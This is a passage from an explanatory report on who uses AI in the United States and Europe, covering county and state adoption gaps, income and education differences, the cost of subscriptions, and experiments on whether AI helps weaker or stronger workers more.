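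In Kansas, AI use is higher in two counties with universities than in the affluent suburbs of Kansas City. *How AI is fueling digital divide* (Joslyn, 2026) cites Microsoft data that put usage at 57.2% in Douglas County, home of the University of Kansas, and 42.5% in Riley County, which has another university, compared with 36.5% in suburban Johnson County. The ten counties with the lowest usage are all rural and well below 15%.

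A similar pattern appears in Minnesota. Axios (2026) reports that two counties with universities ranked second and third in the state for AI use, while the state ranked 38th nationally. AI use averaged 28.4% in Minnesota's metropolitan counties, several points below the national metropolitan average, and 13.1% in its rural counties.

High AI use in a college town is weak evidence about the town's economy. Much of that use is probably for coursework, which doesn't raise local output this year, and many students will take whatever skills they gain to a job in another city. The time of year also affects Microsoft's estimates, which cover January to March, when students are in town. Lavista Ferres notes that the number of young people there falls in summer.

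### Is affluence the reason?

Madeleine Daepp and Scott Counts, two Microsoft researchers, made the earliest map of the geographic gap by counting web searches for ChatGPT in its first six months. *The Emerging Generative Artificial Intelligence Divide in the United States* (2024) reports hotspots in coastal metropolitan areas and cold spots in the South, Appalachia and the Midwest. The counties with the most searches had richer and better-educated residents, and more jobs in technology and finance. When Daepp and Counts accounted for all these characteristics together, the urban-rural difference shrank and education was the strongest predictor.

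A search for ChatGPT shows that someone has heard of it, but not that they use it at work. By 2026 the map of actual use looked rather different. Washington ranked first among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, and Misra and colleagues also single out Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta for high use. Older industrial cities tended to rank lower. Use was still low in Appalachia, where West Virginia ranked last among the states at 20.8%.

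Some of the leading states are not especially rich. Texas ranked fourth, ahead of Massachusetts and Connecticut, where incomes are much higher. The ranking also depends on whether we count how many people use AI or how much they use it. The table compares Microsoft's estimates, as Route Fifty and Lichtenberg report them, with the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI) for August 2025, where 1 is now the American average rather than the world average.

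| Place | AI User Share, early 2026 | Claude AUI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | 40.6% | 3.82 |
| Maryland | 36.5% | 0.98 |
| Utah | 35.7% | 3.78 |
| Texas | 35.3% | below 0.77 |
| Virginia | 34.7% | 1.57 |
| New Jersey | 34.5% | 0.85 |
| California | 34.1% | 2.13 |
| New York | 32.9% | 1.58 |

Texas has a higher adoption rate than California but uses far less Claude per person. Across the states, the highest adoption rate is about twice the lowest, while the highest AUI, in the District of Columbia, is 18 times the lowest. Although the AUI covers only Claude, this suggests that states differ much less in the share of people who have tried AI than in how much people use it.

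Income predicts Claude use less accurately among states than among countries. Anthropic found that it explained about 70% of the variation between countries but less than half of the variation between states. Use rose more steeply with income among states, though. On average, a state with 1% more GDP per head had 1.8% more Claude use per head, compared with 0.7% more for a country.

The District of Columbia may account for some of the steepness. Hundreds of thousands of people commute there from Maryland and Virginia. Their output counts towards the District's GDP, and their Claude conversations at work count towards its use, but the calculation divides both by the number of residents. This makes the District's GDP per person and AUI look higher than they would if everyone worked where they lived.

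The type of work people do seems to predict AI use better than income does. In data from November 2025, Anthropic found that the share of a state's workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in its AUI. Income could still account for more than the remaining third, because programmers earn high salaries, which makes states with many of them richer.

We would also expect a chatbot popular with programmers to be used more where programmers live, so the result may be less true of AI in general. Scribner (2026), in *How small businesses are really using AI around the country*, reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,474 business owners who had completed the bank's training programme. Only 15% used AI to write or fix software, while 64% used it for marketing copy and 66% for productivity. Owners who sign up for a bank's training course are not typical,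 but a florist who needs an advertisement has a reason to use AI even in a town with no programmers.

Microsoft's estimates, which cover many AI products, also suggest that occupation matters. AI use is higher in counties with more jobs in professional services, information, finance and health care, and lower in those with more manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. Misra and colleagues found these differences after controlling for age, median household income and how urban a county is. They tested each industry separately, so the results don't show whether finance, for example, is itself linked to higher AI use or just tends to be in the same places as law firms and software companies.

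The effect of education is harder to separate from that of other factors. Anthropic estimates how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's request. States with more sophisticated requests use Claude more, but the link disappears after controlling for GDP per head and several features of how people use Claude. Daepp and Counts found that education was still linked to awareness after they accounted for their other explanations. They had data on thousands of counties, while Anthropic had only about 50 states, too few to separate causes that so often occur together.

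College towns suggest that a place doesn't need to be rich to use AI a lot, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because a student's income is a poor measure of affluence. A student living on $10,000 a year may have wealthy parents and excellent career prospects. Still, students' lead over a suburb as prosperous as Johnson County is so large that age and coursework must account for much of it.

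Politics doesn't explain much of the geographic differences in AI use. Lichtenberg suggests that attitudes may contribute, since Republicans have warmed to AI more than Democrats and several leading states, including Texas and Utah, vote Republican. But the District of Columbia and Maryland, which rank first and second, are among the most Democratic places in the country, and rural counties, which use AI least, mostly vote Republican.

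The most plausible explanation is that affluent cities use AI more mainly because they have many graduates and office workers, and fewer retired people than the countryside. A rich retirement community would probably have a lower adoption rate than a poor college town. Within a country, as between countries, money may matter more for how heavily people use AI than for whether they use it at all. Money also helps determine who gets a degree or an office job.

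We can't tell from county and state averages which residents use AI. If 30% of a county's residents use it, they could be its richest or its youngest, and the average would be the same.

### Are American states converging?

Claude use became more even across American states in late 2025. Anthropic estimated the speed by comparing each state's AUI in November with its AUI in August:

ln AUI now = α + β × ln AUI a quarter earlier + error

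A state that uses Claude in proportion to its population has an AUI of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so ln AUI measures how far a state is from proportional use. States with AUIs of 2 and 0.5 are equally far from it, in opposite directions. The constant, α, was close to zero, so β is the share of that distance that remains after three months. If β is 1, the distances persist, and if it is 0.5, they halve every quarter.

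Anthropic's simplest estimate of β was about 0.77. At that rate, the distance halves every 2.65 quarters (ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.77), or about eight months. A state that started with an AUI of 2 would be at 1.7 after one quarter and 1.1 after two years. The table shows how much the speed of convergence depends on β.

| β | Half-life | AUI after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
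| 0.77 | 8 months | 1.28 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.89 | 18 months | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 17 years | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.76 |

The last row is Anthropic's benchmark for important technologies of the twentieth century, which took around 50 years to spread fully across the country.

Measurement error makes convergence look faster than it is. Suppose that no state's underlying use changes, but that each sample, which covers about a week, includes some chance variation. A state where people happened to use Claude unusually heavily that week in August will have an AUI that is too high, which will probably fall towards the average in November, while a state with an unusually quiet week in August will tend to rise. Both changes look like convergence in the regression. If chance accounted for 23% of the variation between states in August, the estimate of β would be 0.77 even if underlying use had not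 changed.

Sampling error is only a small part of the problem. Vermont's August figure came from 430 conversations, enough to keep that error to around 5%. Unusual events can distort a state's figure more. For example, Anthropic dropped Wyoming from its November analysis because so much of the traffic there was abusive.

To reduce the effect of luck, Anthropic replaced each state's measured August AUI with a prediction based on the mix of jobs in its workforce, which comes from separate data. An unusual week in August wouldn't change that mix, so it can't affect the prediction. This raised β to 0.89, or to 0.86 when larger states counted for more. At that rate, 90% of the distance would take four to five years to disappear, instead of a little over two. Anthropic's range of 2 to 5 years comes from these estimates.

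These corrected estimates are imprecise. Only the 0.89 differed from 1 by enough to pass even a lenient statistical test, so we can't rule out much slower convergence from these estimates alone. The Gini coefficient for use per head fell from 0.37 to 0.32 in the same three months, which is more reassuring. Chance moves individual states up and down, but if its effect was as large in August as in November, it shouldn't make the states as a group more equal.

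Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with conversations from February, three months after its previous data, and lengthened its estimate to 5 to 9 years. The top five states' share of per-person use had fallen from 30% in August to 24%. Equal use would put it at about 10%, so almost a third of the excess had gone in six months. But the top ten states' share fell only from 40% to 38% between November and February. Equal use would put that share at about 20%, so only a tenth of the excess had gone in three months, equivalent to a β of roughly 0.9.

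Some of the convergence may come from programmers changing products. Anthropic found that coding was moving from the Claude website and app to tools that connect to the model directly, but its state data cover only the website and app. If programmers in California switch to such a tool, California's AUI falls even if they are using AI more. On the other hand, Anthropic (2026) found in June that its newest users bring tasks from lower-paid occupations, as we'd expect if use really is spreading beyond the technology industry. The June report did not update the estimate of 5 to 9 years.

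States could also converge without narrowing the rural gap. Minnesota's AUI could rise to 1 because people in Minneapolis use Claude more, while use in its rural counties stays the same.

### Business use and other countries

Business surveys rank the states differently. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, reports in *America's Workplace AI Temp Check* (2026) that the District of Columbia, Arizona and Colorado had the highest reported business use in the first half of 2026. Arizona ranked near the top even though its Claude AUI was below 0.7 in August 2025. O'Bannon (2026), in *Washington, D.C., Arizona, and Colorado Lead in Reported Business AI Use*, describes business use as rising nationally but varying widely between states.

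Business surveys, such as the Census Bureau's, usually count firms rather than workers, so a plumber who drafts invoices with a chatbot can count as much as a hospital where thousands of people use AI. A state with many small, young firms could rank high even if most of its workers never use AI. The District of Columbia leads on all three measures, so its rank doesn't depend on what we count, but its small area and its commuters make it more like a city centre than a state.

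Most evidence for this kind of gap comes from the United States. Lavista Ferres, who grew up in rural Uruguay, told Lichtenberg that a technological divide between town and country is "kind of the norm" in many countries. That is plausible for AI because young people, office jobs and good internet connections cluster in cities almost everywhere. But the gap might nearly vanish in a small country with good rural broadband, and it could be much wider than the American one in a country where villages have no internet.

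### Could AI hurt the places that use it most?

Earlier automation mostly disrupted the work of less-educated, lower-paid people, but Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that generative AI can do many of the tasks of well-paid office workers. It estimated each area's exposure to AI from the jobs people do there. In San Jose, the largest city in Silicon Valley, 43% of workers could see AI affect at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas, according to GlobeSt (2025). In small and rural counties in the middle of the country, the figure was between 20% and just over 30%.

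So the places that use AI most could also have the most to lose. If AI eliminated one in ten of these exposed jobs, San Jose would lose 4.3% of its jobs and Las Vegas 3.1%. The damage could then spread, because engineers without salaries stop paying for restaurants and childcare, and the city collects less tax. Incomes in San Jose would fall towards those elsewhere, and the gap between places would narrow without anyone in Las Vegas or rural Kansas becoming better off. (Falling rents would be some consolation to San Jose's waiters, if they kept their jobs.)

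The political consequences could also be large. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* examines how exposed areas vote, and Fortune (2026) reports that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024, although Democrats won only a small minority of counties overall. Voters in highly exposed areas may press for policies that protect office workers, while voters in rural areas that get little from AI would have different demands.

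Workers in rich cities whose jobs are exposed to AI may be better able than most to cope with losing them. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimate that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million most exposed American workers are in jobs whose holders generally have a high capacity to change jobs. The remaining workers, more than 10 million, are in jobs whose holders generally have less capacity to do so. Finding work is also harder when thousands of laid-off people with the same skills are looking in the same city in the same year.

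The more hopeful reply is that exposed places will gain new firms and become more productive. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, says that in the limited evidence so far, businesses that use AI more tend to have growing workforces. This doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because a firm already growing has more money to spend on new software and more reason to buy it. The comparison can also miss jobs lost at competitors.

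Lichtenberg's example of the kind of firm optimists have in mind is Fathom AI, a sales platform in Austin that started in early 2026 with three people and $300. Within 12 weeks it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $300,000 a year, with AI agents doing work that would once have required a full sales force. If Austin gets hundreds of such firms, its output will rise, but three people per firm won't replace many lost office jobs. Much of the effect on Austin will depend on whether the firms hire as they grow and where their owners spend the profits.

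High exposure could therefore make a city richer on average while making many of its residents poorer. The gap in average income between San Jose and Toledo, one of the less exposed cities in the Brookings analysis, might widen even as former bookkeepers in San Jose compete for lower-paid work.

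## Do richer and better-educated people use AI more, and is that gap closing?

Household surveys can show which residents use AI, unlike county averages. In June 2025 the Census Bureau asked American adults whether anyone in their household had used an AI tool in the past two months. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 40.2% of those in households with incomes under $25,000 said yes, compared with 76.7% of those in households with $150,000 or more. The gap by education was wider, from 29.6% of people who hadn't finished high school to 74.9% of people with a bachelor's degree.

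Asking whether anyone in a household uses AI probably exaggerates the income gap, because richer households tend to contain more adults. Suppose every adult has a 40% chance of using AI, whatever their income. Then 40% of people who live alone would say yes, compared with 64% of couples (1 minus 0.6 times 0.6). That 24-point gap would come entirely from household size.

The Pew Research Center avoided this problem by asking 5,119 adults about their own use of chatbots in February 2026. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. For a household of three, lower income means below about $51,900 a year and upper income means above about $155,600. Individuals' use therefore does differ by income, with a gap of about 25 points between the lower and upper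 groups. This gap is smaller than the Census Bureau's partly because Pew's lower group includes people with much higher incomes than the Bureau's does.

AI use at work also differs widely by education. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 46% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree had used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those with a high school diploma or less. The difference was even larger in a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025, reported by The Washington Times (2026), in which workers with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use generative AI as those with a high school diploma.

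### Why surveys give higher rates than telemetry

Microsoft estimates that 31.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in early 2026. Surveys from around the same time give much higher figures, even though most include pensioners. Pew's figure was 49%. A survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the polling firm Ipsos found that half of adults had used AI in the past week. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) puts weekly use at 65% in May. Gallup found that 52% of workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

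One reason is that surveys often define AI more broadly than Microsoft, which counts only visits to particular tools. The Census Bureau's examples in March 2026 included voice recognition, so a worker who dictates her emails could reasonably have said yes. In the June 2025 survey, nearly a fifth of people said their household used AI integrated into another product, and Microsoft could easily miss that kind of use.

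Phones may matter even more, because Microsoft has to infer AI use on them from web traffic. If people use chatbots on their phones more than it infers, its estimate is too low. The error would probably be largest for poorer people, who are more likely to have a phone but no computer.

Survey estimates could also be too high, because people who are comfortable online are more likely to answer. Only about 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit answered, and weighting can't fully correct for differences between them and everyone else. People may also misremember when they last used AI. But few seem to make it up entirely, since fewer than 1% of respondents to an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey claimed to use Clarity AI, a fictitious product included in the list.

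People asked only about the past week still report more use than Microsoft finds over a quarter, so the length of the period doesn't explain the difference. The true rate is probably between the telemetry and the highest survey estimates. For inequality, it mainly matters whether the errors differ between rich and poor, and here the surveys seem more reliable because they don't depend on what kind of device people own.

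### Is it income or education?

Rich people are more likely to have degrees, so either income or education could explain both gaps. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, tried to separate them using 7,209 responses to the June 2025 census survey. They estimated how much each characteristic, including age, sex, race and working from home, changes the chance of using AI when the others stay the same.

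| Comparison | Difference in use, in points | With other characteristics held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $150,000 or more, compared with under $25,000 | +37 | +21 |
| Bachelor's degree, compared with no college | +29 | +15 |
| Graduate degree, compared with no college | +38 | +26 |
| Aged 70 or over, compared with 18 to 29 | −31 | −33 |

Income and education therefore both matter, and neither accounts for all of the other's gap. The second column may understate the total effect of education, because a degree often leads to a job that people can do from home, and Ford and Ford hold working from home constant. (Living in a metropolitan area made no detectable difference, but their data put only about half of Americans in one, so many of the rest must live in smaller cities.)

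Income seems to matter less once people have started using AI. The Census Bureau asked users which of seven purposes they used it for, such as finding facts and helping with schoolwork, and the average user chose 2.4. Users with graduate degrees chose about 23% more than those who hadn't been to college. Differences by income were mostly small, though the richest group chose about 15% more than the poorest.

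Ford and Ford, in a paper from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, go too far in concluding that the AI divide is about skills and education, not access. The census survey was online, so it probably missed many people without a good connection, and the richest households still lead the poorest by 21 points after all the adjustments. But they are probably right that cheaper internet wouldn't be enough. In Pew's survey, six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use a chatbot as one. Pew didn't ask whether cost was a reason.

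### Using AI and paying for it

Very few people pay for AI themselves. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 114 billion credit- and debit-card transactions by 174 million consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of American consumers paid for an AI product from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, and 2.4% paid for one from OpenAI. Nearly all of those who paid were on basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

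Consumers with incomes above $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay for generative AI as those with incomes below $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people. In Pew's study, upper-income adults were 1.6 times as likely as lower-income adults to use a chatbot, so paying seems hardly more unequal than using, although the two studies define income groups differently.

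The card data probably understate the gap in access to paid AI because they leave out subscriptions bought by employers. They would not count an analyst whose bank gives her an expensive plan, for example. Epoch AI found that people with employer-paid subscriptions were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans. People who paid for their own subscriptions fell in between.

Most people may not value AI enough to pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used choice experiments to estimate how much Americans would have to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. In March 2026, the median was $11.40, well below the $20 price of a typical subscription. The mean was $124.50, almost eleven times the median, so a minority must value chatbots very highly.

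### Could AI companies raise their prices?

If AI companies can charge much more, poorer users will find it harder to afford the best versions, and owners will keep more of the gains. Egan and colleagues estimated a model of demand to see how likely this is. It builds on a 2007 model by the economist Matthew Gentzkow, and separates two reasons why someone might subscribe to both ChatGPT and Claude. She may like AI in general, or each product may make the other more useful. In simplified form:

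value of both = value of ChatGPT alone + value of Claude alone + Γ

The two products are complements, like a printer and ink, if Γ is positive, and substitutes if it is negative, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable. Egan and colleagues follow the same people over time, which helps them distinguish a positive Γ from enthusiasm for AI.

Suppose ChatGPT is worth $30 a month to someone, Claude is worth $28, and both together are worth $40. Γ is then −$18. If each costs $20, she buys only ChatGPT because it leaves her $10 better off, compared with $8 for Claude and nothing for both. If OpenAI raises its price to $23, she gains only $7 from ChatGPT and switches to Claude.

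Egan and colleagues found that consumers are very sensitive to price and increasingly treat the main products as substitutes. People differ a lot in how much they like AI, but much less in which company they prefer. Depending on the company, only 20% to 45% of customers stay for a year, and switching rises when a major new AI model comes out. Their economic model therefore predicts that companies will have little power to raise prices and that consumers will get a large share of the value.

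The prediction depends on no company getting far ahead of its rivals. Consumers care about quality, so a company with a much better AI model could charge more for it, and the people who could afford it would gain an advantage over free users. The prediction also covers only consumers, who provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's. We can't infer from competition for consumers how much a hospital or a bank would pay to avoid changing its AI supplier.

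### Different products have different users

The income gap also depends on the product. Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 American adults in March and April 2026 and compared the household incomes of people who had used each service in the past week. Half of American adults live in households with incomes of at least $100,000, so we can calculate how much more likely the richer half is to use each service than the poorer half.

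| Service | Weekly users from households with $100,000 or more | 90% confidence interval | Use in the richer half divided by use in the poorer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 75–84% | 4.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 64% | 60–67% | 1.8 |
| ChatGPT | 60% | 58–62% | 1.5 |
| Grok | 56% | 51–62% | 1.3 |
| Google Gemini | 56% | 53–58% | 1.3 |
| Meta AI | 37% | 32–41% | 0.6 |

Claude's figure comes from only 201 users, but even the lower end of its interval is far above 50%. Claude also has far fewer users than ChatGPT. In a separate analysis of the same survey, Epoch AI found that between 3.0% and 4.4% of adults used Claude each week. Data on Claude, including Anthropic's comparisons of states and countries, may therefore overstate how closely AI use in general is tied to income.

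Meta AI is the only one of the six that people in the poorer half are more likely to use than people in the richer half. This may be because Meta has put it into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which people of all incomes already have. Claude, by contrast, is something people have to seek out, and many of its users write software for a living. If so, companies could quickly narrow the gap in adoption by adding AI to popular apps. The gap in what people gain from AI might narrow less, since someone who uses Meta AI just to settle an argument in a group chat still counts as a weekly user.

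### Workers who do the same job

Much of the variation in AI use at work is between people with similar jobs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. By the last round, 62% of respondents used generative AI, and 45% of workers used it in their jobs. The researchers showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which they did and which AI regularly helped with.

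About 81% of programmers and 80% of chief executives used AI at work, compared with 14% of janitors and 11% of fast-food workers. But occupation accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in whether a worker used AI. In many occupations, a large minority of workers used it.

The same was true of individual tasks. The task a worker was doing accounted for 11% of the variation in whether they used AI for it. Adding education, age, sex and race raised this to 13%. Allowing for each worker's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44%. For example, two paralegals may both draft contracts and look up cases, but one may use AI for all of their tasks while the other uses it for none.

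An education gap in AI use can be important for inequality even if education is a poor guide to whether a particular person uses AI. Suppose half of workers have degrees, and 60% of them use AI for a task, compared with 40% of those without. That is a large gap, but it would account for only 4% of the variation between individuals, because both groups include many users and many non-users.

Clerical workers use AI far less than researchers would expect from the tasks in their jobs. Only 8% of receptionists used it, compared with a predicted 54%, and 30% of customer-service representatives did, compared with a predicted 61%. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules about confidential data, standardised procedures and weaker technical skills may all contribute. AI could harm these workers without benefiting them if their employers automate their tasks before they have learned to use it themselves.

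Some of the difference between individuals may come from experience. Among people who used AI at work, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. But early users may just be keener on AI. To account for this, Bick and colleagues looked at each task a worker does and calculated how often other people use AI for that worker's other tasks. Workers were more likely to use AI for the task if that rate was higher. The researchers estimate that a 10-point rise in use for a worker's other tasks raises use for the remaining one by about 5 to 7 points. Using AI at work also seemed to make people more likely to use it at home.

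These estimates assume that keen users do the same tasks as their colleagues in the same broad occupation. That is doubtful, since an employee who enjoys AI may volunteer for data analysis and leave phone calls to someone else. Experience still seems a plausible part of the explanation, and it could help or hurt latecomers. People with a head start are extending AI to more of their work, but their lead is less than half a task, which is small enough for others to catch up.

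A worker's tendency to use AI may also partly reflect the employer's policies. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares Europe and the United States and finds that use is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) covers Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and finds that younger workers and men were more likely to use ChatGPT. The main barriers for non-users were employers' restrictions and the need for training. Telling workers what AI could do changed their beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it. Giving workers access and time to practise may therefore increase use more than an information campaign would.

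### Is the education gap closing?

In the United States, the education gap didn't close during 2025. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from a research organisation based at the University of Chicago, gives the share of adults who used AI at least occasionally:

| Use | Education | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | High school or less | 39% | 50% |
| Personal | Bachelor's degree or more | 59% | 78% |
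| At work | High school or less | 27% | 38% |
| At work | Bachelor's degree or more | 58% | 74% |

The education gap grew from 20 to 28 percentage points for personal use and from 31 to 36 at work. As with rich and poor countries, the gap looks less worrying as a ratio. Graduates remained about 1.5 times as likely to use AI in their personal lives, and went from 2.1 to 1.9 times as likely to use it at work. Chance could account for changes of this size, because NORC surveyed only 1,100 to 1,250 people each time, with a few hundred in each education group.

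The gap seems unlikely to close quickly. About seven in ten non-users in Pew's survey said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year, and only 5% thought it highly likely. But people aren't always good at predicting what technology they will use, and some non-users may start unintentionally when a chatbot appears in an app they already have.

Europe has a similar gap. In 2025, 49.0% of people with high education used generative AI, compared with 25.7% with medium and 22.3% with low education, according to a working paper from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions (Adăscăliței, 2026). Adăscăliței notes that the large difference is between people with a university-level qualification and those without one. Among those without one, education seems to make little difference, but the low-education group includes many teenagers who are still at school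 and use AI a lot.

A gap like this could be a passing stage, since graduates were also early to use the internet. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compares the two technologies when they were about equally common. For each country, Watanabe took the share of people aged 16 to 74 who used generative AI in 2025, then found the year in which internet use was closest to that share. If the difference was more than 5 points, the country dropped out. This left 16 of the 35 countries, including these three:

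| Country | Technology and year | Everyone | Low education | High education | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | AI, 2025 | 37.9% | 20.2% | 50.6% | 30.4 |
| Spain | Internet, 2003 | 36.6% | 14.9% | 71.2% | 56.3 |
| Portugal | AI, 2025 | 38.7% | 14.6% | 63.4% | 48.8 |
| Portugal | Internet, 2007 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 89.5% | 65.6 |
| Czechia | AI, 2025 | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.8% | 8.6 |
| Czechia | Internet, 2005 | 32.1% | 25.7% | 72.7% | 47.0 |

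Across the 16 countries, the median gap in use between the high- and low-education groups was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet. The AI gap was smaller in 15 of them. The high-education group was typically 2.8 times as likely as the low-education group to use AI, compared with 3.9 times for the internet. The difference in ratios is less certain than the difference in gaps. In Portugal, for example, the ratio was higher for AI, and the overall difference was no longer statistically clear after Watanabe removed five countries that were matched to the first year of internet data.

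Czechia's low-education group used AI more than the average Czech, probably also because teenagers were counted as poorly educated. But teenagers are only part of the explanation. When Watanabe compared only people aged 25 to 54, the gap was still smaller for AI in all 12 countries with enough data, by a median of about 22 points.

The growth in the number of graduates is a bigger problem. Because graduates use new technology more, a country with many of them can reach 38% overall even if each education group uses it less. The same national rate may therefore mark an earlier stage of adoption for AI than for the internet. When Watanabe matched countries to allow for this, the AI gap was only about 10 to 12 points smaller than the internet gap, and only seven or eight countries remained in the comparison. The finding that the AI gap is smaller seems fairly solid, but it is probably more than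 half the size of the internet gap.

The 16 countries are also mostly in southern and eastern Europe. Germany, France and Sweden are missing because their internet use was already too high when the data began, so we don't know whether the result holds there. Watanabe expected to find a smaller gap and had seen some of the figures beforehand. The analysis plan isn't public, but the data and code are public, so other researchers can check the calculations. In earlier work on the United States, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that AI's early spread by education looked much like the personal computer's, but they compared the technologies by years since launch, not by how many people used them.

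A smaller gap at this stage may still not close. The internet gap had to shrink as nearly everyone went online, because graduates couldn't go above 100%. AI use may level off well below 100% if many people remain uninterested. Watanabe's data count anyone who used AI at least once in three months, so they can't show whether graduates use it more heavily. In the U.S. Census Bureau's March 2026 survey, 75% of graduates who had ever used AI at work had done so in the past week, compared with 59% of users with a high school diploma or less.

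## When people use the same AI, who gains more?

In most experiments where people do the same task with the same AI, weaker performers gain more than stronger ones. The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 support agents at a large American company that sells software to small businesses, as the company introduced an AI assistant. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered customers' technical questions by chat.

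### The customer-support study

The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The assistant's developer trained it on past support chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could ignore.

Agents got the assistant at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because the developer had only two people to train them. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had just got it with agents who were still waiting. In simplified form, they estimated:

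issues resolved per hour = agent + month + experience + β × (has AI) + error

The agent term accounts for lasting differences between agents, and the month term for anything that affects everyone, such as tax season. β is the gain from having AI. Managers chose who got the assistant first, and the agents they chose were already better than those who never got it. The agent term removes that difference, but it wouldn't remove the bias if managers picked people who were about to improve anyway. A small randomised pilot gave similar results, although the researchers had no data on its control group and so compared its participants with other agents.

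On average, AI raised output by 0.3 issues an hour, or 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided agents into five groups by their earlier speed, success rate and customer satisfaction. Output rose by 36% in the weakest group and didn't change significantly in the strongest, whose success rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Newcomers also gained more than experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

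The best agents' output didn't fall. It should have if the pattern had arisen without AI, from weak performers improving after a bad spell and strong ones slipping back after a good one.

The researchers think the assistant passed on the best agents' habits. Weaker agents' messages came to resemble those of stronger ones, and some of the improvement seems to have lasted. When the system crashed, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they got it, but only if they had tended to follow its suggestions. Crashes were rare, so this result is uncertain.

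### Other trials in which the gap narrowed

An early experiment with ChatGPT had similar results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and let a random half use the chatbot. Those with access finished 40% faster, their work was 18% better, and the differences between workers shrank. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* describes a similar experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, where AI improved the work of weaker consultants by about 43% and that of stronger ones by 17%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of such evidence, reports that software that writes up doctors' notes mainly saves time for doctors who were slow at it.

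AI can also narrow the gap between education groups. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave the same business problem to adults with and without education beyond high school. Without AI, the better-educated group led by 0.548 standard deviations, so its average member did better than roughly 71% of the other group. AI cut the lead to 0.139 standard deviations, which lowers that share to about 56%.

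The gap between the more- and less-educated groups reappeared in a follow-up exercise without AI. Heavy AI users did much better in the follow-up only if they had also worked hard on the original task. AI had mostly helped the less-educated group complete the task rather than learn how to do it.

At Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, an AI assistant narrowed the gap in customer ratings between the best and worst customer-service agents, partly because the best agents' ratings fell. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the company randomly chose which agents could use the assistant, which diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Access raised customers' ratings of chats with the weakest fifth of agents by 0.81 points on a 1-to-5 scale and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28.

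The top agents used the assistant less than half as often as the weakest, and the researchers found no sign that it gave the top agents worse suggestions. When the top agents did use it, they replied more slowly and more of their customers came back within ten minutes with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a good routine by drawing these agents into other customers' chats, though the evidence for that is statistically weak. All the agents had less than a year's experience, so even the top fifth were fairly new to the job.

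### When strong performers gain more

Business advice from AI had the opposite effect in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 640 owners of small businesses, such as poultry farms and fast-food restaurants. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp. The rest got training guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

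The researchers then surveyed the owners' revenue and profit over two months and found no clear effect on average. But performance rose by about 15% among owners who had been doing better than the median and fell by about 8% among the others. In the published version, the fall is nearly 10%, and the researchers say only that high performers "may have benefited".

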